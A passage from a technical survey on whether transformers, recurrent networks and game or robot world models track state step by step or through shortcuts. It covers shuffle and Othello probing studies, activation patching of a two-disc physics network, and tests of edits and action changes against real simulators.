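A right turn of ABC gives CAB, as in the simulator. Each round combines the changes in pairs, which halves their number, so T shuffles take log₂T rounds, rounded up, or 3 rounds for 8 shuffles and 7 for 100. A transformer can do this for all positions at once if each position combines its own change with the one stored 1 place back, then 2 places back, then 4, and so on.

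Liu and colleagues prove that transformers can simulate any semiautomaton in this way, with a depth proportional to log T. The width must grow with the number of states, but it stays manageable for the six orders of three objects. Some machines need even less depth. One layer is enough for parity, because attention can add up the inputs and the rest of the layer can check whether the sum is odd. Two layers are enough for a body that moves left or right along a row of cells and stays put when a wall blocks it. Once the network has found the last time the body was at a wall, it only has to add up the moves since then. For shuffles of five objects, however, a fixed depth almost certainly can't work for sequences of every length.

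Liu and colleagues also trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 semiautomata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every semiautomaton, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99% accurate on new sequences. These networks are too shallow to apply 100 updates one after another, so they must use shortcuts. In the task with walls, some attention heads picked out the last contact with a wall, but Liu and colleagues do not claim that their networks generally follow the constructions in their proofs.

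### Telling the algorithms apart with swaps

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) worked out how several algorithms for tracking the order of shuffled objects would appear in a network's internals. They fine-tuned language models, mostly a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, to output the order of three or five objects after every shuffle in a sequence of 100.

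Their swap uses two sequences that differ only in the first shuffle. They ran a model on the changed sequence and, in one layer, replaced the hidden states of the first t positions with those from the original sequence. They then checked how large t had to be to restore the original final answer. In a step-by-step network, the effect of the first shuffle moves forward one position per layer, so the required t grows by one per layer. If the network combines changes, the required t doubles with each layer.

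| Algorithm | Positions where a probe can read the order at layer l | Positions to replace at layer l |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | about l | about l |
| Combining changes | about 2ˡ | about 2ˡ |
| Fixed depth | all, after a fixed number of layers | the whole sequence, after the same number of layers |
| Parity first, then combining | parity at all positions early on, the order at about 2ˡ | about 2ˡ if both sequences have the same parity, otherwise the whole sequence |

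Parity here means whether the total number of two-object swaps is even or odd. It rules out half of the possible orders. The eight shuffles above are eight swaps, an even number, so only ABC, BCA and CAB are possible.

Every model that Li and colleagues describe in detail matched either the second or the last row. In models that matched the last row, replacing a long but incomplete prefix in the middle layers led to predictions with the wrong parity, because the final position had already received the parity of the changed sequence. When both sequences had the same parity, these models looked like the ones that only combine changes. Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step simulation, even though the models output each of the simulator's successive states. So even when a probe reads each state correctly at its own position, the network may not have computed that state from the previous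 one.

The order of the training data alone sometimes decided which algorithm a model learned, so neither the simulator nor the accuracy of the predictions determines the algorithm. Li and colleagues also caution that these patterns are necessary but not sufficient, so a model that matches a row of the table may use a more complicated mechanism.

### Writing the states down

A transformer can take more steps if it writes out each intermediate state and reads it back before computing the next one. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to do this for machines with 60 states. By swapping activations, they found that the next state came mainly from late layers at the position of the latest written state. In the most important of these layers, they could assign 90% of the neurons to particular states. Two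 histories activated nearly the same neurons if they led to the same state, and different ones otherwise.

Errors deliberately introduced into older written states hardly affected accuracy, but an error in the latest one reduced it to 0.017. The network evidently relies on the latest state, as a step-by-step simulation should. However, this score doesn't show that the network continued correctly from the wrong state, because guessing among 60 states would score about the same. A better test would compare the network's output with what the simulator computes from the same wrong state.

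Zhang and colleagues treat this sensitivity as a weakness, and training on sequences with such errors raised accuracy to 0.896. However, this training also makes the network respond less like its simulator. The retrained network largely ignores the edit because it recovers the true state from other information, whereas an edited simulator would follow the edit.

Removing the written steps seems to favor shortcuts. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gradually deleted the steps during training until the network gave the final state directly. Wide networks succeeded more often than deep ones with the same number of parameters, whereas depth should have helped if the steps had moved into successive layers. Accuracy on inputs from an unfamiliar distribution also fell as the researchers deleted more steps.

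### Local rules in Othello

The original Othello network also has too few layers to apply one move per layer. Combining changes to the whole board is impractical because the construction's width grows with the number of states, and 64 squares with three possible contents each allow about 3 × 10³⁰ boards. Another proposal is that the network assembles the board from many small rules about particular squares.

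*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* traces one such rule. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". The simulator would follow the row until it found another disc of the player's color, but this rule doesn't check colors. It will be wrong in some games, for example when the move encloses discs only along the column, so other rules would have to outweigh it. One hypothesis in the paper is that the network computes the whole board with many rules like this.

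*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence for local rules in the later layers. Singh and colleagues fitted a decision tree to each neuron, with at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move on any path. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. For each square, they chose two patterns of discs that each make a move there legal, and switched off the neurons that respond to one of them. The move's probability fell by 0.057 when it was legal through that pattern, compared with 0.031 when it was legal through the other, so the neurons have some of the specific effect expected from their rules. But even when Singh and colleagues left out the center of the board, where the results were weaker, the probability fell below 1% of its original value in only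 7.7% of cases. They conclude that they are missing other mechanisms.

These neurons mostly concern the step from the board to the legal moves. Local rules in that step are consistent with the simulator, which also checks legality by looking for enclosed lines. The shortcut would be in the step from the moves to the board, where the evidence is mixed. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* assigned neurons to rules for flipping discs, kept only the neurons whose rules applied to a given move, and set the others to their average activation. In most layers, this predicted flips no better than setting every neuron to its average. The essay calls this mild evidence against the local-rule account, because the experiment tested only one kind of rule and may have contained a programming error.

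The same essay found that attention copies a disc's color from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. A simplified version of this mechanism agreed with the real attention layers on 81.8% of the occupied squares. The mechanism would let the network take rough boards from earlier moves and correct them layer by layer, which is neither a strict simulation nor just a collection of independent rules. In each layer, the probe's board was accurate up to some point in the game and then got worse. One could measure how far this point moves from one layer to the next and compare the result with the patterns Li and colleagues predicted for shuffles.

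### Network C

Network C is a complete shortcut for a body on a line. Like the clock program that prints a + b·t, it stores the starting position x₀, the velocity v and the time t, and computes the position as x₀ + v·t. Suppose x₀ = −1 and v = 2. At t = 2 the body is at 3, and C predicts 5 for the next step, as the simulator does. We now want to change the velocity to 1.

| Edit at step 2 | Stored values | Next three positions |
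|---|---|---|
| Simulator: set v to 1 | x = 3, v = 1 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Network C: set v to 1 | x₀ = −1, v = 1 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Network C: set v to 1 and x₀ to 1 | x₀ = 1, v = 1 | 4, 5, 6 |

As with the clock program, changing the velocity without moving the body requires resetting x₀, here to x − v·t = 3 − 1·2 = 1.

An alignment that defines the current position as x₀ + v·t produces this correction. The definition is x₀ + 2v at step 2 and x₀ + 3v at step 3. Each of these is an invertible linear map, so C passes every swap of position or velocity if a researcher may fit a new map at every step. But x₀ and v stay the same from one step to the next, and only the map changes, by one additional v. The simulator's rule "add v to x" is then in the researcher's alignment rather than in the network, so an alignment that can change with time can't expose this shortcut.

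### Tests that can expose a shortcut

C fails if we require one linear alignment for all steps. Suppose we fit the map at step 2, where it computes position as x₀ + 2v, and use it again at step 5. The body is now at 9, and after we set its velocity to 1 it should move to 10. The fitted map keeps x₀ + 2v = 3 fixed, so it sets x₀ to 1, and C predicts 1 + 1·6 = 7. In general, the prediction is off by (t − 2) times the change in velocity, so it is best to test the map at steps far from those used to fit it. This test only works if the alignment isn't allowed to multiply v by the clock.

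Changes in the middle of a run make the formula x₀ + v·t itself insufficient. Suppose the simulator sometimes gives the body a kick, which changes its velocity by k at step i, and includes the kick in the network's input. The position is then

xₜ = x₀ + v₀·t + Σᵢ kᵢ·(t − i),

where v₀ is the starting velocity and the sum covers all kicks so far. With a kick of −1 at step 2, the next position is −1 + 6 − 1 = 4, as it should be. Network C would have to reset its stored values after each kick, which means it would have to work out the current position. But another network could compute the sum directly by adding up the effects of all kicks in parallel. Kicks therefore rule out C but not every shortcut.

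Collisions are harder to skip because a body's state determines whether and when it collides, but they don't rule out shortcuts. For a body that bounces between two walls without losing speed, a network can compute x₀ + v·t as if the walls weren't there, then fold the result back into the space between them. With several discs in a plane, each collision depends on the ones before it, and there is generally no formula that skips them. A network that still predicts correctly after many of these collisions is more likely to be following the state, at least from one collision to the next.

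Shortcuts can run out of layers on longer sequences, but accuracy on those sequences does not reliably show whether a network uses a shortcut or simulates each step. Li and colleagues' models were nearly perfect up to about their training length, then their accuracy dropped steeply. Step-by-step networks can fail in the same way. Zhang and colleagues' transformers wrote out every state, but after training on sequences of up to 20 inputs, their accuracy was 0.99 at length 20, 0.24 at length 24 and zero at length 30. Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, studied looped transformers, which apply the same few layers repeatedly and can therefore take more steps on longer problems. In some tasks, these networks solved longer problems correctly without consistently representing the intermediate states.

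The most direct test is to swap an intermediate state and let the network continue. In the example with eight shuffles, the order after the fifth is BAC. If we replace it with ABC and apply the last three shuffles, the simulator ends with CBA instead of CAB. A network that combines changes doesn't use the order after the fifth shuffle to compute the final one, so it still gives CAB. The swap has to come after the network has computed the order at that position, because an earlier edit could change the fifth shuffle itself, which would affect the final order under either algorithm.

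Liang and colleagues made swaps of this kind in looped transformers trained to follow chains of up to 11 relations between entities, such as from a person to an employer to a city. In one type of swap, they copied the current entity from another run. The network usually applied the next relation in its own chain to the copied entity, even beyond the 11th relation. In the other type, they used chains of 14 relations and replaced the state at the fifth. The sixth entity then matched the expected one in 90.6% of cases, and the final answer did in 73.4%. These results are good evidence for step-by-step computation on this task. The lower match rate for the final answer shows why it's important to check later steps as well as the next one.

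A useful control is to swap in a state from a run that reached the same simulator state by a different route. This swap should change nothing. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) compares swaps between runs in the same state with swaps between runs in different states, although it infers the states from the network's activations. Network C would fail this control if we copied only x₀ and v from a run at a different time. For example, a body that started at −7 with velocity 2 is also at 3 after five steps. If we copy its x₀ and v into the run at step 2, C predicts −7 + 2·3 = −1 instead of 5. Copying the clock as well removes the error, so the researcher has to decide in advance whether the clock is part of the state.

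### Is a correct shortcut a defect?

Liu and colleagues call shortcuts "perfectly valid" ways to represent step-by-step computations. Shortcuts give the right answer and are much faster on parallel hardware. For a body on a line, the shortcut x₀ + v·t is also the textbook solution, and skipping the intermediate positions doesn't make it defective. Some researchers build simulators that don't advance step by step. Zerihun and Lee (2026), in *Time Without Timesteps*, train a network for each part of a system to predict its whole trajectory, then look for trajectories that agree with one another. They present this as an early exploration rather than a replacement for ordinary solvers.

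Shortcuts can fail because they introduce variables that the training data may not cover. A network that finds parity by counting has to learn which counts are odd, and it may never have seen some of those counts in training. Liu and colleagues found that their transformers made more mistakes when the share of ones differed from that in training, and that the errors depended on the count. A recurrent network made no errors because it only had to learn how to update one stored bit from one input. The transformers had learned the shortcut incompletely, however, and would have avoided these errors with a correct rule for every count.

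A complete shortcut isn't a defect if the goal is to predict, although a good score on familiar sequences can't establish that the shortcut is complete. A shortcut does make it harder to change the simulated world partway through a run. Network C can still be controlled, but one has to know how its stored values relate to the current position at each time. In a network that combines shuffles, the order after the fifth shuffle is available at that shuffle's position, but changing it there doesn't affect the later positions. One would have to edit the combined changes that those positions use.

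## Does a single edit last? Experiments on a two-object model

If someone sets a body's velocity to −1 in a simulator, the update rule carries that single edit into every later position and collision. A network matches this only if its own dynamics carry a single change to the hidden state forward in the same way. Most of the edits to boards and discs had to affect only the next observation, and those in Rayworld lost their effect one frame later because the transformer could still use the unedited frames.

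A recurrent network cannot look back at earlier frames, so if researchers also withhold all observations after the edit, it has to compute the rest of the run from the edited hidden state. This is hard because the changed velocity has to move the body at every step and may cause or prevent a collision, while small errors add up. Even without edits, a network's internal dynamics may not follow its environment well. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) tested three models used for control tasks and found that high reward did not imply faithful dynamics.

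Liu and Chen, of Fudan University in Shanghai, tested lasting edits in a small recurrent network. (*RolloutFaith* draws a similar distinction between immediate and lasting repairs in much larger models.)

### Two discs and a network trained on edited runs

The simulator moves two discs of radius 0.25 in a square arena, where they bounce off the walls and each other. It is deterministic, and each step lasts 0.25 time units. The state consists of eight numbers, a two-dimensional position and velocity for each disc. The network receives all eight with a little noise added, so it does not need to compute velocities from positions. It receives input at steps 0 to 4, none at steps 5 and 6, and input again at step 7, where the edit takes place. It then runs for 12 steps without input.

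The model's hidden state has 192 numbers. Each disc has a memory of 48 numbers and a smaller block of 16, and the two discs share a memory of 64. A new observation goes only into the two small blocks and reaches the memories one step later.

Half of the training runs were edited. Each of the 4,096 ordinary runs had a twin with the same history and noise, in which one velocity component changed abruptly at a step between 5 and 9. The network therefore learned what follows a sudden change of velocity. Before editing the hidden state, Liu and Chen checked that the network could continue correctly when it read the changed velocity as an ordinary observation. On three networks not used to develop the method, at least 92% of runs met their criteria in every test.

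### A patch along four directions

Let z be the hidden state after the network reads the true observation at step 7, and z′ the hidden state after it reads the edited one. The difference z′ − z is the change that a perfect patch would make. Liu and Chen computed it for 1,024 edits and used a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors is largest. The r strongest directions form the columns of a matrix Uᵣ. The patched state is

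z* = z + Uᵣc,  with c = Wᵀq + b.

The r numbers in c determine how far to move along each direction. The list q has 12 entries: the eight numbers of the current simulator state and the requested change to each of the four velocity components, all rescaled to comparable sizes. Liu and Chen fitted W and b by linear regression on the same 1,024 edits. This patch needs only the simulator's state and the requested change, without the second run that an interchange intervention requires.

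They tried 1, 2, 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 32 directions on three networks. Four was the smallest number that met their criteria in at least two networks, both with and without collisions. They don't assign a physical meaning to any single direction, but four is a natural result when the requests can change four velocity components. Such a small number is also less surprising because z′ − z can be nonzero in at most 32 of the 192 numbers, since both histories are identical until step 7 and the new observation goes only into the two small blocks.

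### Twelve steps without correction

Liu and Chen then fixed the procedure and trained three new networks, fitting new directions and a new map for each. They measured five errors in every run, including the error in the edited velocity right after the patch, the average error over the next 12 steps, and the largest error in a variable that should not have changed at the moment of the edit. A run passed if all five were within set limits. For a network to pass, at least 80% of runs had to pass in each of two groups of 256, and the network also had to meet conditions on median errors and controls.

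| New network | Passing runs, no collisions | Passing runs, collision in the unedited run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

The rule set in advance required two of the three networks to succeed in both groups, so the result counts as a replication. Random patches of the same size failed in all three networks. The controls with no patch, a patch for the wrong disc, or a patch at the wrong time also gave the required results.

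The percentages look less impressive when the edits are compared with the errors allowed. Liu and Chen changed velocities by 0.066, 0.132 or 0.264. In the group without collisions, their limit for the edited velocity allows an error of about 0.14 to 0.16, depending on the disc and the axis. A network that forecast the unedited motion perfectly, with no response to the edit, would therefore meet this limit and the other four for the two smaller edits. For an edit of 0.132, for example, its average error over the 12 steps would be at most about 0.20 on their scale, below the limit of 0.287.

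If the three sizes are equally common, up to two thirds of the runs without collisions could pass with no edit. A network would then need to get only 40% of the largest edits right to reach 80%. The third network's 71.1% is barely above the two-thirds baseline, but the second network could not have reached 100% unless the patch worked. A separate score for the largest edits would be more informative. The baseline is harder to work out for runs with collisions, because a small change in velocity can have large effects later.

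Liu and Chen also tested patches that changed both velocity components of one disc, although they had not fitted the directions or the map to such combined changes. Across three networks, the patch passed in a median of 90.1% of runs, compared with a median of 97.0% when the network received the new velocities as an observation. The patched runs had a root-mean-square error of 0.157 in positions and velocities. Patches for the wrong disc or with the wrong combination of velocities did not have the intended effect. The method therefore extends to some new combinations of edits, at least within the range of sizes it was fitted on.

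### The failed position edits

The same method did not produce convincing position edits. Liu and Chen shifted one coordinate of one disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 and left the velocities unchanged. The patched runs met the criteria in all three networks, but so did runs with no patch and runs with a random patch. The patch also failed the check that required it to do better than a patch aimed at the wrong disc.

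Liu and Chen conclude that the position patch lacks the required evidence, not that the network has no position to edit. The limits again explain much of the result. The limit for an edited velocity, if applied to positions, allows an error of at least 0.22 in the group without collisions. This is more than the largest shift, so a test with these limits can't distinguish a working position edit from no edit. Larger shifts would be needed to find out whether this network's positions can be changed.

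### Where the correction goes

Chen and Liu followed the effect of the velocity patch through the later steps. They call the difference between the patched and the unpatched hidden state the correction. To predict how it develops, they used the network's Jacobian, a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in the current hidden state on the next one. If δ₀ is the correction at the moment of the edit and J₀, J₁ and so on are the Jacobians along the unedited run, then after k steps

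δₖ ≈ Jₖ₋₁ ⋯ J₁J₀δ₀.

The same product turns the four original directions into four transported directions. Chen and Liu compute these from the unedited run, without using the later patched states.

A body moving along a line with air resistance illustrates this with a two-dimensional state, made up of position x and velocity v. At each step, x becomes x + v and v becomes v − 0.1v². The Jacobian has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1 − 0.2v), so it changes from step to step as v changes. The body starts at x = 0 with v = 2, and the edit raises v to 2.5. The table's last column gives the share of the correction's squared length that lies along the velocity axis, where the edit was made.

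| Step | Unedited (x, v) | Edited (x, v) | Correction | Predicted by Jacobians | Share along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 2) | (0, 2.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | 100% |
| 1 | (2, 1.6) | (2.5, 1.875) | (0.5, 0.275) | (0.5, 0.3) | 23% |
| 2 | (3.6, 1.344) | (4.375, 1.523) | (0.775, 0.179) | (0.8, 0.204) | 5% |

The Jacobian has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.6) at step 0, and rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.68) at step 1. Their product has rows (1, 1.6) and (0, 0.408), which turns the edit (0, 0.5) into (0.8, 0.204). The predicted direction contains more than 99.8% of the actual correction at both steps, although the velocity axis soon contains very little of it. The edit persists, but most of its effect is now in the position, as it should be.

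The recurrent network shows a similar pattern. One step after the patch, 0.8–13.7% of the correction lay in the original directions and 86.9–97.4% in the transported ones. After 12 steps, the shares were similar, at 1.4–10.6% and 87.8–98.3%. Four random directions out of 192 would contain about 2% on average, so in some cases the original directions contained no more of the correction than random directions would.

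The motion of the discs explains only a small part of the drop at the first step. With a time step of 0.25, changing a velocity by 1 moves the disc by 0.25, so in the simulator's own variables 94% of the correction would still be in the velocity. The network's design probably matters more. The patch goes into the two small blocks, but at the next step the network recomputes their contents from its memories, so the correction lasts only if it moves into the memories.

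This is a problem for a fixed alignment. Suppose a researcher takes the four original directions to be the network's velocities and tests this one step after the patch by copying the values along them from the patched run into the unpatched one. The copy would transfer at most about 14% of the correction and would probably fail, even though the patched run continues correctly. It would fail because the researcher had looked along the wrong directions, not because the network had lost the new velocity.

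The original directions also worked at other steps. Liu and Chen applied the patch fitted at step 7, unchanged, to steps 5, 6, 8 and 9, and two of the three networks passed each time. But in each of these tests the network received an observation at the step of the edit, so the small blocks had the same role as before. The tests suggest that a new velocity can be entered in the same place at different steps, but the network may keep it somewhere else afterwards.

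### Restarting from the predicted correction

The transported directions might contain most of the correction and still miss the part that affects later forecasts. To check this, Chen and Liu added the correction predicted by the Jacobians to the unedited hidden state at a later step and let the network run from there. They scored the forecasts by recovery, which is 0 for the unedited run and 1 for the original patch.

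Across nine networks, each tested with and without collisions, the median recovery ranged from 0.744 to 1.034, and 17 of the 18 medians were above 0.85. Seven of the nine networks also met stricter criteria both with and without collisions. These criteria included comparisons with reversed corrections and with corrections for the wrong disc. A tenth network had already failed the check of its ordinary forecasts.

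Chen and Liu repeated the test with an LSTM, another common type of recurrent network, which has a single memory for both discs instead of separate blocks. It needed six directions instead of four. They also made the test easier by taking the initial correction from the hidden state after the edited observation instead of predicting it from the request. The transported directions contained 93.6–99.7% of the correction, and recovery was between 0.894 and 0.986. The correction therefore also moves into predictable new directions in a network without separate blocks.

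The Jacobians are exact only for very small changes, and the patches were not that small. In a separate test, Chen and Liu used the Jacobians at the unedited state to predict how the full patch would change the next eight outputs. The median error was 19–42% of the actual change without collisions and 62–116% with them. An error above 100% is worse than predicting no change. The method has difficulty with collisions because it relies on the unedited run, and the edit may alter when or whether two discs meet.

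### Why four directions are not a state

Four directions are enough to set a new velocity, but they don't form a four-variable model of the world. A set of variables is a self-contained state if its next values depend only on its current ones and any outside input. The simulator's eight numbers meet this condition, but the four directions don't, because the patch relies on the rest of the hidden state for the discs' positions and everything else the edit leaves alone. Liu and Chen fitted a linear model to the network's updates and found that only 1.6–2.8% of the one-step effect of a change along these directions stayed within them.

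The transported directions aren't a small state either, because they differ from run to run and computing them takes the Jacobian of the full hidden state. To claim that the network computes as the simulator does, one would need an alignment of all eight variables, and neither study looks for one. The studies do show that one can control at least some of these networks through velocity for 12 steps.

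Both preprints come from the same two researchers and use the same small world, so independent replication would be valuable. Grant and colleagues provide some support from their study of recurrent counting networks. Swaps in some of these networks also had to stay correct over many later steps, and they usually did. However, that task involves counts rather than motion and has no collisions.

The training data also limit the result. The patch imitates how the hidden state changes when the network reads an unexpected velocity, and half of the training runs contained one. Liu and Chen also trained networks on unedited runs alone. When these networks read a change to both velocity components as an observation, 88.1% of their forecasts passed, compared with 95.7% for networks also trained on single-component edits. The error at the last step was 0.179, compared with 0.130. Networks can handle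 most of these changes without training on any, but Liu and Chen did not try the four-direction patch on the networks trained only on unedited runs.

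## Published world models for games, control and video

Liu and Chen designed their two-object network for the experiment, but other researchers have tested world models built to play games or control robots. These models predict the next observation from earlier observations and an action, such as a joystick move, so that an agent can plan or practice without the real environment. The environments are video games and physics programs that anyone can still run, so researchers can use them as the reference simulator. But the models predict pictures, or features computed from pictures, so researchers must first work out which simulator state a prediction corresponds to.

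### Probe directions in two Atari models

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, studied two models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each frame into a 4 × 4 grid of codes and predicts the next codes with a ten-layer transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame by diffusion, starting from noise and removing it in several steps. Each game's memory supplied the true positions and scores for 10,000 frames.

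In Breakout, linear probes for the ball's horizontal position reached an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, while probes for its vertical position reached only 0.58 and 0.57. In Pong, both models reached at least 0.95. Probes recovered the paddle's position and the score almost perfectly in Breakout, but a linear probe on the raw pixels did just as well, so these results don't show that the models learned anything about them. The ball's position in IRIS came mostly from the codes, since the probe already reached 0.83 before the transformer and gained only 0.02 from it. None of the probes were for the ball's velocity, which a model needs to predict where the ball goes next.

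To find out whether IRIS uses these directions, Zhang shifted the hidden state of its sixth transformer layer along them in Breakout,

h′ = h + α·w,

where w is a probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength of the shift. The outcome was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions with and without the shift. It rose with the size of α, with a correlation of about 0.97 for the ball and the paddle, and Zhang concludes that the model uses the probed directions.

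Almost any direction would give a correlation this high, even one unrelated to the game, as long as it had some effect on the output. For small shifts, the divergence grows with the square of the strength, and evenly spaced numbers starting at zero have a correlation of about 0.97 with their squares. Zhang reports no random directions for comparison. The size of the change is more informative. At α = 40, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle but only 0.002 for the ball, so the shift meant to move the ball hardly changed the prediction.

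This measure also doesn't capture what changes in the prediction. A shift meant to move the ball to the right would score equally well if it removed a brick. To test the shift against the simulator, one could write a new ball position into the game's memory, run the game for one frame, and compare the result with the edited prediction. Zhang read the game's memory but did not change it.

### Repairing a prediction and letting it run

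In *RolloutFaith*, Yao and colleagues compare edited predictions with what happened in the environment. They trained their own copies of three published designs: DIAMOND, the recurrent model DreamerV3, and the transformer-based model STORM. The tasks were Crafter, a survival game on a grid of tiles; Cartpole, a pole balanced on a moving cart; and CoinRun, a platform game with generated levels.

Each model first reads real frames and then predicts four frames on its own. The researchers edit its activations while it generates the fifth. The model then predicts eight more frames without further edits. The researchers compare this run with an unedited run that has the same actions and random noise. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how much of the terrain or how many tiles the model gets right, or how well the predicted cart and pole overlap with the real ones. The gain is the edited run's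 score minus the unedited run's.

These edits are meant to correct predictions that have drifted from the frame that actually followed, with no variable changed in the simulator. A successful edit shows that a correction at this place in the network can help, but it doesn't show that editing the network to give the cart a new position would produce the right future.

Yao and colleagues compare ten fitted editors with a reference swap, which copies in the activations that the model computes from real observations. In DreamerV3 and STORM, these observations include the frame the model is trying to predict. The swap is therefore a benchmark for what an edit at this place could achieve, not a method anyone could use in practice. The fitted editors estimate the correction, usually from the current activations and a description of the target picture. One of them is a version of Liu and Chen's low-rank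 patch, whose average gain over the next eight frames ranged from −0.10 to 1.09 points. The table shows the gains of the reference swap and of the best fitted editor in each case.

| Model and task | Swap, edited frame | Swap, next eight frames | Best fitted editor, next eight frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.23 | 10.76 | 0.31 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 5.97 | 9.01 | 0.32 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.62 | 4.14 | 2.25 |
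| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.71 | 1.24 | 0.32 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 0.52 | 0.92 | 3.22 |
| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.06 | 1.20 | 0.38 |
| STORM, Crafter | 8.32 | 3.62 | 2.06 |
| STORM, Cartpole | 12.05 | 8.90 | 0.66 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 6.17 | 3.35 | 0.44 |

The swap improves the later predictions in all nine combinations and beats the best fitted editor in eight, although for STORM on Crafter the difference could be due to chance. As the period grows from one frame to eight, the swap's average gain shrinks for all three models on Crafter and for DIAMOND and STORM on CoinRun. On Cartpole, it grows for all three models. A gain can also grow because the unedited run gets worse, so this doesn't mean that the edited runs become more accurate with time.

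In one run of STORM on CoinRun, the swap raised the accuracy of the predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, but this was still higher than the 61.3% in the unedited run. Yao and colleagues picked this run because it shows a clear repair followed by a decline. The swap's average gain for STORM on CoinRun was 6.17 points at the edited frame and 2.65 points eight steps later.

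The fitted editors had only 15 to 36 training examples per task. In 68 of 90 cases they did worse on new episodes or levels than on the ones used to select them, and in 25 cases a helpful edit became harmful. Some edits were too small. For DIAMOND on Crafter, an editor called LoReFT, which learns a few directions and how far to move along them, gained 0.18 points, and the reference correction gained only 0.48 when shrunk to the same length. Other edits pointed in the wrong direction. For STORM on Cartpole, LoReFT gained 0.59 points, while a reference correction of the same length gained 10.02.

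LoReFT was also the editor that beat the swap, gaining 3.22 points against the swap's 0.92 for DreamerV3 on Cartpole. But it gained the same 3.22 points when the researchers requested no change to the picture. It had apparently learned to correct this model's errors in general, whatever the request. That is useful for forecasting but is not evidence that one can set the cart's position through the hidden state. A second version of LoReFT, trained on the four frames after the edit instead of the edited frame, raised the gain for DIAMOND on Cartpole from 0.32 to 3.24 points, but this gain was also the same when no change was requested.

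The models sometimes predicted poorly. On CoinRun, DIAMOND's predictions were on average less accurate than repeating the last real frame. Yao and colleagues had also planned to include Breakout, but their detector found a ball in 86.4% of DIAMOND's predicted frames, 5.1% of STORM's and none of DreamerV3's. The copy of STORM came from an interrupted training run, so these figures don't measure what the designs can do when fully trained. Still, one has to check that a model predicts an object at all before editing the object's position.

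### Which part of the model carries the repair

To trace a repair, the researchers reset one part of the model's state to its unedited value one step after the edit, then let the model run to step 24. If the gain disappears, that part carried the repair. The table gives the average gain of the reference swap on Cartpole over steps 9 to 24.

| Model | Nothing restored | Newest frame or code restored | Older frames or memory restored |
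|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND | 12.88 | −1.20 | 11.97 |
| DreamerV3 | 1.22 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| STORM | 5.54 | 2.44 | 2.74 |

DIAMOND keeps no hidden state between steps and predicts each frame from the previous four. A repair can therefore persist only in those frames, and it persists mainly in the newest one. Restoring the newest frame removes the gain from the repair, even though the edited frame is still among the other three.

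DreamerV3 draws a random code for each frame and carries a recurrent state from one step to the next. The edit changes only the code. Its effect enters the recurrent state at the next step, and after that the code hardly matters. Chen and Liu saw something similar in the two-object network, where a new velocity entered through small input blocks and lasted only if it moved into the memories. STORM predicts from its current code and a stored history of earlier steps, and the repair depends on both.

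Restoring one part leaves the model in a mixture of edited and unedited states that no ordinary run produces, which could itself do damage. Yao and colleagues checked this in three of the nine combinations by repeating the restoration after random edits of equal length. On Cartpole, restoring DreamerV3's recurrent state or either part of STORM did much more damage after the reference swap than after a random edit. They have no such control for DIAMOND. The parts are also large, so this experiment narrows down where to look for the cart's position but does not identify a specific variable that represents it.

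### Changing the action instead of the activations

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) changes the action rather than the activations. It makes the same change in the environment and in the model, starting from the same state. A faithful model should predict the change's effect in the environment. Like any edit to the input, this tests the model's behavior rather than its internal variables, but here the simulator does supply the outcome of a real intervention.

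The main experiment used Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and measured its torso speed after five steps. The model, LeWorldModel, is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts features of the next video frame instead of the frame itself, so Vakalis had to read the speed from those features with a linear probe. Before scoring the model's predictions, she tested the probe on real frames. It read the current speed with an R² of 0.58 to 0.61 in three trained networks, but the R² was only 0.13 to 0.20 for the effect that changing an action had five steps later.

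The R² of the networks' predicted effects was between −6.33 and −3.36. Predicting no effect at all would have been more accurate. Even at −3.36, the squared error is more than four times that of the baseline.

A model can forecast well and still get the effect of a change wrong, because the effect can be a small difference between two forecasts. Suppose a runner reaches a speed of 5.0 with an extra push and 4.9 without it. A model that predicts 4.95 with the push and 5.0 without it is off by about 2% at most, but it wrongly predicts that the push slows the runner down.

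Vakalis found that the predicted features as a whole changed in nearly the right direction, with a cosine of 0.85 to 0.89 between predicted and real changes. But the part of the change that the probe uses to estimate speed was almost unrelated to the real effect, and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. The networks may have predicted the wrong speeds. They may also encode speed differently in predicted features than in real ones, in which case the fixed probe gives wrong estimates. Vakalis does not rule out that a non-linear probe would find the correct effects. The linear probe is weak even on real frames, where it explained at most a fifth of the variation in the effects.

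Other models failed less badly. Five versions of PreJEPA predicted almost no effect on Cheetah, with an R² between −0.005 and 0.064, compared with about 0.39 when the probe read the real outcomes. On Finger Spin, a task in which a robot finger spins a hinged object, three LeWorldModel networks scored −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37, compared with 0.73 to 0.79 for real outcomes. All the predictions were less accurate than readings from the real outcomes, but those readings are a demanding standard because they come from frames that already show what happened.

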